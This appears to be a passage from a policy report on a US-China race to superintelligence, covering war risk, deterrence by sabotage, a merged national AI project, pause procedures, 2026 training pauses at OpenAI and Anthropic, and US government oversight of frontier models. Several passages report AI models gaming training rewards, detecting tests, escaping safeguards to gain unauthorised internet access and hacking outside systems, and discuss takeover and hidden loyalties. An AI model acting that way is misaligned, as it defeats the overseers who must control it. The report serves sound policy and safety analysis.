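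### Three ways to race without a war

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might build ASI without a serious risk of war, and reject them all.

Even if China has not noticed how important ASI is, and so is not racing, an American government might still want to race so that it can finish before China notices. That plan would be hard to combine with a public call for a new Manhattan Project, though, and the article in *Qiushi* suggests that some people in the Chinese Communist Party already recognise ASI's importance.

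The United States might instead try to hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think China would notice, for the same reasons they expect inspectors to be able to check compliance with an agreement.

Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. That would require a very close race in which both countries put almost everything they had into AI. The United States would then not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner's safety plan depends on.

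A fourth possibility is that China takes ASI seriously but still decides that attacking is a bad idea. Rendall and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might in the section on war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use.

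The history of nuclear weapons supports these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It then let China build the bomb. But it risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A deliberate attack on American data centres therefore seems unlikely while ASI remains a theory. Rendall and colleagues think it would become much more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

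They also describe how war could start without anyone planning it. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, so a state that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of that decision, is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each conclude from the evidence that they would win and refuse to back down. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which might lead to war anyway.

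### What happens in war games

Nobody has seen two states race to ASI, but people have simulated such a race in a game. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build "radically transformative AI". After almost 200 hours of play, an interviewer asked the three senior facilitators which patterns recurred.

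Companies usually sided with their own governments, which split the players into an American bloc and a Chinese one. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in all the games. Several teams often tied for first place in the race.

Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, and they usually did so only after governments had nationalised the companies or formed partnerships with them. This gives some support to government control of AI as a way of reaching agreements, rather than of winning. Players who had agreed to slow down often deceived one another. The facilitators came to see a promise to respect the independence of both democratic and undemocratic governments as critical. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if China had made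 such a promise.

Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that the loser of a race would attack. The games are fairly weak evidence of how often this would happen. The findings depend on the facilitators' judgement, players face no real consequences for ordering a missile strike, and the designers wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore the future. The games are more useful for showing what a losing side might want, which was often a guarantee of its own survival. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal includes such a guarantee, but he would offer it only once the United States was clearly winning, when a frightened rival might already have attacked.

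### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They have reason to do so whether or not the bid would succeed, because success would leave them at the winner's mercy and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. They might begin by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, launch open cyberattacks or even bomb the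 data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy enough to sabotage.

This is why they reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It could work only if rivals accepted permanent domination, or a risk of extinction, rather than use force to stop the project. They want the United States to compete by making its own chips and adopting AI in its economy and armed forces, while working to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to agree on which provocations would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to know what is happening inside.

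The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger retaliation. Everyone would know if a nuclear bomb had destroyed a city, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look much like an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A rival would have to decide which of them counts as a bid for dominance, and when. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes between threatening force to uphold agreed safety standards and launching a pre-emptive strike partly because no standards exist. MAIM would probably be safer with agreed standards, but it would then depend heavily on diplomacy.

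Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise other objections:

- **Belief.** A state will hold back only if it expects its rivals to attack, so MAIM works only if leaders on all sides already believe in it.
- **Better security.** As projects get better at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missiles may become the only credible threat. One mistaken report about a data centre could then start a war.
- **Better algorithms.** Sabotage can destroy a large data centre, but as algorithms improve, a dangerous project might no longer need one.
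- **Hostile AI.** States that expect sabotage may train their systems to fight and outwit rivals, which could make those systems harder to control.

They don't reject deterrence outright, because it might allow a few more years for safety research and diplomacy, and they are unsure whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what a Manhattan Project might provoke than as a plan for living with superintelligence.

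### Why speed makes control harder

A race could avoid war and still end with an AI that nobody controls. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that if AI would provide a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both more harmful and more likely.

Losing control of an ASI that gives a decisive military advantage would be very harmful almost by definition, because a system that can defeat every other military can presumably defeat its owner's. Loss of control also seems more likely with such a system. It would have to beat all the other advanced AI systems of its day as well as ordinary armies, so its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast, perhaps because AI was improving AI. Control methods that worked on the previous system might then fail on one many times more capable, and researchers would have very little time to invent new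 ones. Competition would also push both countries to move people from safety work to making systems stronger.

The argument shows that a sudden leap is riskier than slow progress, but not how much riskier. The risk could rise from 1% to 2%, or from 10% to 50%, and those increases would justify very different policies.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why faster development leaves less time for safety research. Suppose a company releases a new generation of AI every year and its safety team needs nine months to understand each one. If the company doubles its pace, it will replace each system after six months, before the team has finished. The team does less work at each level of capability, so it knows less when the company reaches the most dangerous one.

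Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on AI progress, because researchers need powerful models to study and may soon get AI to do much of the research. That may be true, but powerful models would also arrive under slower development, and researchers would have longer to study and use each one. Racing would help safety research only if it brought in enough extra money and computing power to make up for the lost months, and companies in a race have strong reasons to spend those resources on winning.

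Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. A test that finds a model deceives its developers is of little use unless somebody can stop the model's release, and a company or government committed to winning the race may be unable to do so.

They count five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Misaligned AI could take over. People could use obedient AI to seize power, a danger that bears on who should run a national project. A rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could cause society to collapse. Or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing the same, until nobody was really in charge. Only the first is mainly a technical problem of making AI do what people intend.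 The others also call for laws, treaties and new institutions. These take time to build, and a race would make them harder to negotiate.

Current systems give some reason for concern. Rendall and colleagues note that AI models already knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and can often tell when someone is testing them. Even a state that distrusts its rivals has a reason to help them keep control of their AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government today could likewise publish its AI safety research without waiting for a treaty.

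### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks it might be safer to reach AGI sooner. In her chapter of the collection, she argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another in the period before AGI arrives, when none of them knows what the others have. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about rivals' intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more visible progress would shorten this period, she argues. AGI might then help governments avoid wars, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

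Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, speeding up would remove many years of uncertainty, but it would achieve much less if AGI is only a few years away, as many forecasters now think. She also assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power, though she admits that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opened up and its rival did not. Her argument depends on this openness, but races tend to make states more secretive.

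Openness would not always reassure China, either. China would have less to fear if it could see that American companies were mainly building office software, but if it saw that an American project was three months from a decisive advantage, it would know how long it had left to attack. Kreps therefore makes a better case for openness than for speed. Brundage disagrees with her about speed because he thinks companies are already cutting corners on safety to keep up with one another.

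A more common argument for racing is that if the United States stopped and China went on, people everywhere would still face the danger of losing control, but less careful Chinese developers would decide how many precautions to take. In RAND's model of the race, states keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. The problem may also extend beyond two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, some led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could afford to train a frontier model today, but better algorithms might change that.

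Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens because, they say, no government has that certainty. That is a fair point, but a president who thinks China will probably race still needs an answer.

The answer depends partly on whether the United States would be the more careful developer. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

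The United States could also keep a strong AI industry without trying to be the first to build ASI. Katzke and Futerman think it can pursue a general lead in technology without joining such a race, and Hendrycks and colleagues want it to compete hard on chips and military AI. This approach would give China less reason to attack than an open bid for ASI would, and the United States could still respond if China made such a bid. It would be difficult to sustain if ordinary commercial progress led to ASI anyway, because both governments might fail to recognise when competition had become a bid for dominance.

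## One national project or several companies

Ordinary commercial progress could lead to ASI whatever the two governments intend, so it matters who is running the American effort at that point. It could be a few competing companies, as now, or a single project that has absorbed them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by researchers at Forethought, compares how the two arrangements would affect racing, security and power. "Western" in practice means American, because nearly all the leading developers outside China train their models in the United States.

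### Racing at home and abroad

When companies compete, each wants to release its next model first, and safety testing delays the release. A merger would remove this pressure, but the Forethought researchers think the benefit might be fairly small. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could make separate companies slow down together. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build products that customers trust. The researchers therefore compare a merged project with well-regulated companies. They list the possibility that Congress never passes good rules among the ways they could be wrong, since a merger would then look better than they suggest.

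The effect on China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has less reason to hurry, so speeding up American work now could reduce racing later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so more efficiently than the United States. The net effect depends on which country speeds up more.

Leaders might also not use a longer lead to pause, as Futerman warned, because stopping would be politically harder after they had merged the companies to beat China. Forethought thinks the crucial time to pause is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI would first threaten human survival and safety research would be especially valuable.

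### What would speed a project up or slow it down

Public money speeds up AGI only if private investors would not have supplied the same money. The New Atlantis points out that the yearly investment already committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, is roughly the same share of American output as the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. A government programme of that size would therefore add fairly little. The trillions that Aschenbrenner expects from Congress would add more, if chip factories and power stations could meet the demand.

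Pooling chips would probably help more. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). If three companies with equal computing power merged, their largest training run could use three times as many chips. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, so the merger would bring the next big run forward by about a year. This gain would come only once, and would be smaller if the project kept serving the companies' customers, who need many of the same chips. The merged teams could also share methods they now keep secret from each other and stop repeating each other's experiments.

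Alarming other countries with a merger would speed up the race. If China responded by spending more on AI and spying more, American leaders would have a new reason to hurry, even if they had planned to use their lead for safety.

Bureaucracy is a disadvantage of a single national project. Running an AI laboratory involves thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which data to collect and which experiments to stop. When several companies compete, the best-managed one determines how fast the field advances, and researchers can leave the others. A single project has only one management, and if that is mediocre, the project could waste much of its extra computing power. A single project would also try fewer ideas.

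The project could also lose talented people. Aschenbrenner expects its core researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a secure facility and less freedom to leave. Katzke and Futerman think these measures might deter the best candidates, many of whom could earn a great deal elsewhere.

Finally, a project with no American competitors could pause without handing the lead to an American rival. A pause would also delay AGI, but the project's leaders could choose when to do it. Stopping for a month after a worrying test of a human-level system might do a lot for safety, unlike losing a month to paperwork in the first year.

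### When China's response decides

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose that separate American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48, giving America a 12-month lead. A merger saves eight months by pooling chips and loses three to bureaucracy and departures, so the merged project gets there in 31 months. The new lead then depends on how much time China saves by responding.

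| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| Merger, China doesn't respond | Month 31 | Month 48 | 17 months |
| Merger, China saves 2 months | Month 31 | Month 46 | 15 months |
| Merger, China saves 8 months | Month 31 | Month 40 | 9 months |

The merger lengthens the American lead if China's response saves China less than five months, and shortens it if the response saves more. The response might be large if China's government isn't yet racing to build ASI, because it would then have a lot of room to speed up. It might be small if China can't get enough chips. Forethought's researchers expect China's response to cancel most of the American gain, but they don't estimate it in months.

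Even where the lead grows, the merger doesn't add to the total time available for safety work. If the United States used its whole lead to pause, it would have until month 48 without a merger, but only until month 46 with one if China saved two months. The merger moves some of the waiting from before AGI to after it. That could still be a good trade, since researchers learn more from studying a human-level system than from guessing about one, but only if the project waits.

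### One target for spies

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging might not reduce the number of ways in, because a very large project could have more buildings and employees than the separate companies had combined.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 49%. If the merged project also faced a 20% risk, merging would cut the danger by more than half. But if the merged project were a more valuable target and its risk rose to 50% as a result, merging would not reduce the danger. The government could also lower the chance of at least one theft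 to about 20% without a merger, by helping each company cut its own risk to 7%.

Forethought's researchers don't know whether a merger would make theft of model weights less likely overall. They think it would protect the weights more from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have even more reason to try.

### Who could stop the person in command

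The Forethought researchers worry most about concentration of power. A merger would remove the rival experts who are best able to expose wrongdoing. It would also tie AI development more closely to the White House, because the president would not have to divide his or her attention among several projects. And it would reduce public access to advanced AI. Companies sell their best systems partly because their competitors do, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself.

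Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish once the dangerous period is over, just as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He may be right in the long run, but until then the project would have systems far better than anyone else's, and that is when its leaders could most easily seize power.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI could overpower foreign armies, as supporters of racing assume, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy at home. Aschenbrenner fears permanent totalitarian rule, and Rendall and colleagues likewise reply that an American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States.

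Some supporters of a national project share this worry. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and proposes controls similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that nobody can use the technology unchecked. But that chain of command mainly stops people other than the president from launching nuclear weapons, and does little to restrain the president.

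Aschenbrenner replies that power over terrible weapons is nothing new. The American armed forces could already seize control of the country, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. He argues that a single chain of command, subject to laws and courts, has worked for centuries. He adds that company security is so poor that an unvetted employee could misuse superintelligence unnoticed.

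To compare the two positions, suppose an American developer is six months ahead of everyone else and has the world's only ASI, which can break into almost any computer network. The person in command secretly orders the ASI to collect blackmail material on judges and members of Congress.

If the head of a company ordered break-ins and blackmail, the order would plainly be a crime. The FBI could investigate, a court could issue warrants, and the president could send in troops if necessary. Other companies' AI systems, only six months behind, might detect the break-ins, and their staff would know what to look for. The danger is that the blackmail would work before anyone acted. Aschenbrenner is right that the company's own board would be a poor safeguard against this.

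If the president is in command, Congress can still hold hearings and judges can still forbid the operation, but the president runs the agencies that would investigate and can classify the evidence. No American company outside the project has a comparable system, and most of the experts who might have noticed the break-ins now work for the project. Constitutional checks have lasted for centuries partly because rulers needed thousands of people to carry out their orders and some refused, whereas the ASI can carry out this order by itself.

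With a six-month lead, several companies therefore seem safer, mainly because somebody would be more likely to find out. If the lead were so long that no other system could detect anything, the other companies would be little help. Aschenbrenner's argument is better in that case, because a president at least has a legal duty to obey the courts and faces a Congress with some power to inspect the project before it finishes. So the argument for several companies depends on keeping any one of them from getting too far ahead.

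In either case, it would help if the ASI itself refused. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a system needs moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Somebody would also have to check that its developers had not secretly trained it to favour them, a danger Forethought calls "secret loyalties". Independent experts at other companies would make this harder to hide, though fierce competition can give a company's head an excuse to skip the checks.

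### How confident Forethought is

The researchers call their analysis a rough note. Their best guess is that a merger would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but they consider the question "very unclear" and say nobody should be very confident that merging is a good idea.

Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is. They put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut the chance of a takeover by a tenth and raise the chance of a dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would lower that chance by only one point. At 50%, the reduction would be five points, more than the added risk of dictatorship, so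 someone with that estimate should support the merger.

The researchers name several other ways they might be wrong. It might be possible to secure one project but not several, or China might hardly speed up. Someone might also design a project whose leaders could not abuse it, although the researchers have not yet seen a convincing plan. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

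They also think the quality of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could run only safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Both designs need a competent government, so anyone who opposes a merger because officials would run it badly should also expect them to regulate badly.

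The Forethought researchers doubt that a merger is inevitable. If it were, they would agree with the people who argue that it is better to start early and do it well. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop a leading company from pulling away, the government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms).

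### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government could make a merged project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to merge the companies. She gives the government three priorities, although the abstract refers to four. It should keep measuring how hard it is to control systems smarter than people. It should stay able to quickly abandon AGI development if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence and without taking away rivals' sovereignty.

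She then proposes seven safety features:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can also object formally through a representative who keeps their names secret.
2. Both junior staff and leaders can pause training in an emergency.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approves or forbids risky steps.
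4. Auditors check that the project follows its own rules, while a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival projects and prepares for crises such as a theft, a threat of attack or an attempt to seize power from inside.
6. A team outside the core project, perhaps at a national laboratory, develops ways to verify a treaty.
7. The board sets limits on how much of the project's own research AI may take over.

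The pause procedure is based on Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. If a junior engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment, she tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. That colleague has no contact with the model, so it can't persuade them to let the run continue. The engineer might have an hour to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team, who would report a credible threat to the board within several more hours.

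Before training resumes, the technical teams must give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The board must also approve, by supermajority, the start of a model's training, its use within the project and its access to new systems. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses will probably be necessary.

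Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage of a single national project over separate companies. The project could set one standard for when to stop, without the risk of a less careful American competitor overtaking it. Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if such a competitor overtook it. But the project's leaders would still worry about China, and she acknowledges that fear of a rival could lead them to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

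Her board's independence also depends on the president. She models its appointments on those of two nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president chooses and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of one of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A president who wanted to move quickly could dismiss members of an AI board in the same way.

These features address loss of control much better than concentration of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves out of her report. The board would decide whether a system is technically safe, and others would decide its strategic use. In the blackmail example, the board might have approved the ASI as perfectly obedient, even though its obedience would be the problem.

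Many of the features would work in private companies too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it had not yet met the standard Hastings-Woodhouse wants.

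### Whether a company can stop

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 are relevant to Aschenbrenner's claim that competing companies could not pause for safety. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company admitted to "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

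OpenAI paused at a bad time for its business. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that investors were disappointed that it was so far behind Anthropic. A company that was losing money and trailing a rival still stopped some of its most important work, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible.

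But the pause covered only some training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said new models would still come out soon and the delay would affect later ones. Astra was on sale by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a joint pause with rival companies, which might be hard to agree.

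OpenAI paused training again that month after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and said that it expected to pause again. The earlier pause, which also followed alarming behaviour by a model, had lasted two weeks, far short of the three-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagines officials weighing.

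Anthropic's behaviour shows how little outsiders can see of a company's training decisions. In mid-August it said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). That pause may have been under way when the company said it didn't need one. Some Chinese internet users had a similar doubt about OpenAI, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a training run that is going badly.

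Nolan thought the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing down so much that customers would leave. This is close to Forethought's "race to the top", though the need to keep customers limits it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. The need to keep staff can therefore push a company towards caution even when competition for customers doesn't.

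The best evidence of voluntary restraint is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would not begin the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. But these steps are small, and a two-week wait would give researchers little time to understand a system that might be able to build its own successor.

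The companies don't seem to think voluntary pauses are enough. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not case-by-case decisions. The government could impose such pacing on several companies without merging them, although it would not bind developers in China.

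## How much control over AI the US government has taken

By early December 2026 the US government had forced one AI company to withdraw two finished models and persuaded another to limit a release. It gained this influence mostly through export law and informal requests, which Congress did not have to fund or approve. It had not merged the AI laboratories, taken one over or publicly started a programme to build AGI.

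### The commission's later reports

In 2025, the USCC did not publicly repeat its call for an AGI programme. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and none of the public ones proposes such a programme. The eighth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and may include some version of the idea.

The commission later described quantum computing as a race too. It asked Congress for a "Quantum First" goal by 2030, and wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had argued similarly for the AGI programme, telling colleagues to assume that China could surprise them. Such a presumption is hard to disprove, because China would also show little visible progress if it were hiding its work.

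The 2025 list shares one feature with the original Manhattan Project. The commission proposed a drone factory that the government would own and private firms would run, the same arrangement used for the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

In 2026 the commission made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme among them. The AI proposals it describes are narrower. Chinese open-weight models would need independent security reviews and time-limited permits for sensitive uses in the United States, such as critical infrastructure. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

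Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, had also changed his emphasis. In August he called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a commission paper from March, still quotes the 2024 definition of AGI, but it argues that Chinese manufacturers that use AI produce data competitors can't copy from the internet, and that open models let them do so without the best chips. On this view, controls on the chips used for training might succeed and still leave China with an advantage. This is close to Ding's view that applying a technology widely matters more than inventing it first.

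The 2026 report also gives Congress less cause for alarm. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commission called China's "resulting gap in compute" "substantial" and attributed it mostly to export controls. So the commission, which made the Manhattan Project proposal famous, seems to have dropped it, at least in public, without explaining why.

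### Projects with the Manhattan name

The executive branch used the Manhattan Project name for something other than the proposed project. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025. His department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project. That day, about 1,000 scientists at nine of the laboratories tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. The department later chose land at Oak Ridge and three other federal sites for data centres that private companies would build and mostly pay for.

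On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compares in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for science, and AI agents would propose experiments and help run them. The research subjects include nuclear fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

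The order provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced investments of about $320 million, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part. Scaled to today's economy, the Manhattan Project cost more than 800 times the announced investments.

The mission's early work was mostly preparation. In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 problems to work on, and the order set an August deadline for showing that the platform could help with at least one.

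Neither Wright's slogan nor the Genesis Mission commits the government to building AGI. The mission uses AI to speed up science, whereas the commission wanted a programme to acquire AGI. The companies that joined the mission also kept control of their frontier models. Better scientific models could still bring AGI closer, and a national laboratory with good computers and staff with security clearances would be an obvious place for a secret project.

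### The June order

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which had alarmed the White House that spring, led to a different kind of intervention, an executive order on frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", and signed a narrower version on 2 June. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called Trump before he changed his mind.

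The order sets up a process with three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
2. The agencies design a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before wider release.
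3. The developer and the agencies choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early. A company that runs power stations could then use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals had the same tool (Roll Call (2026) describes this part of the order).

The order also rules out any mandatory licence. Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how much that promise mattered. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies that the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial oversight. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, welcomed the structure but thought Trump should have made it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried instead that the order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided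 the usual rulemaking and court review.

### A licence in practice

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. These controls let the department decide which foreigners may receive sensitive American technology. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use, but Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. It restored them on 1 July.

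OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice. A company may legally release a model without asking, but it now knows the possible consequences if the government objects.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong that pressure could be. Suppose that withdrawing a model already on sale costs a company five times as much per day as delaying a release, because customers have built products on the model. A 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's would then cost as much as a 95-day delay. If a 30-day review would remove the risk, the company should accept the review when it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above about 32%. A company that thought the chance was lower might decline it. The pressure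 increases if the company can't predict how long a withdrawal would last, and Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would get its models back in under three weeks.

An ordinary licence has published criteria, deadlines and usually a right of appeal. The government classified the tests for covered models and, as Conner points out, had not released the framework by October. Outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with other governments. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Anyone who opposes a national project because it would give a president too much unchecked power has reason to dislike this arrangement too. It leaves several companies in competition,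 as Forethought's researchers prefer, but lets officials favour one company over another without having to explain why.

### Chips and a chief executive

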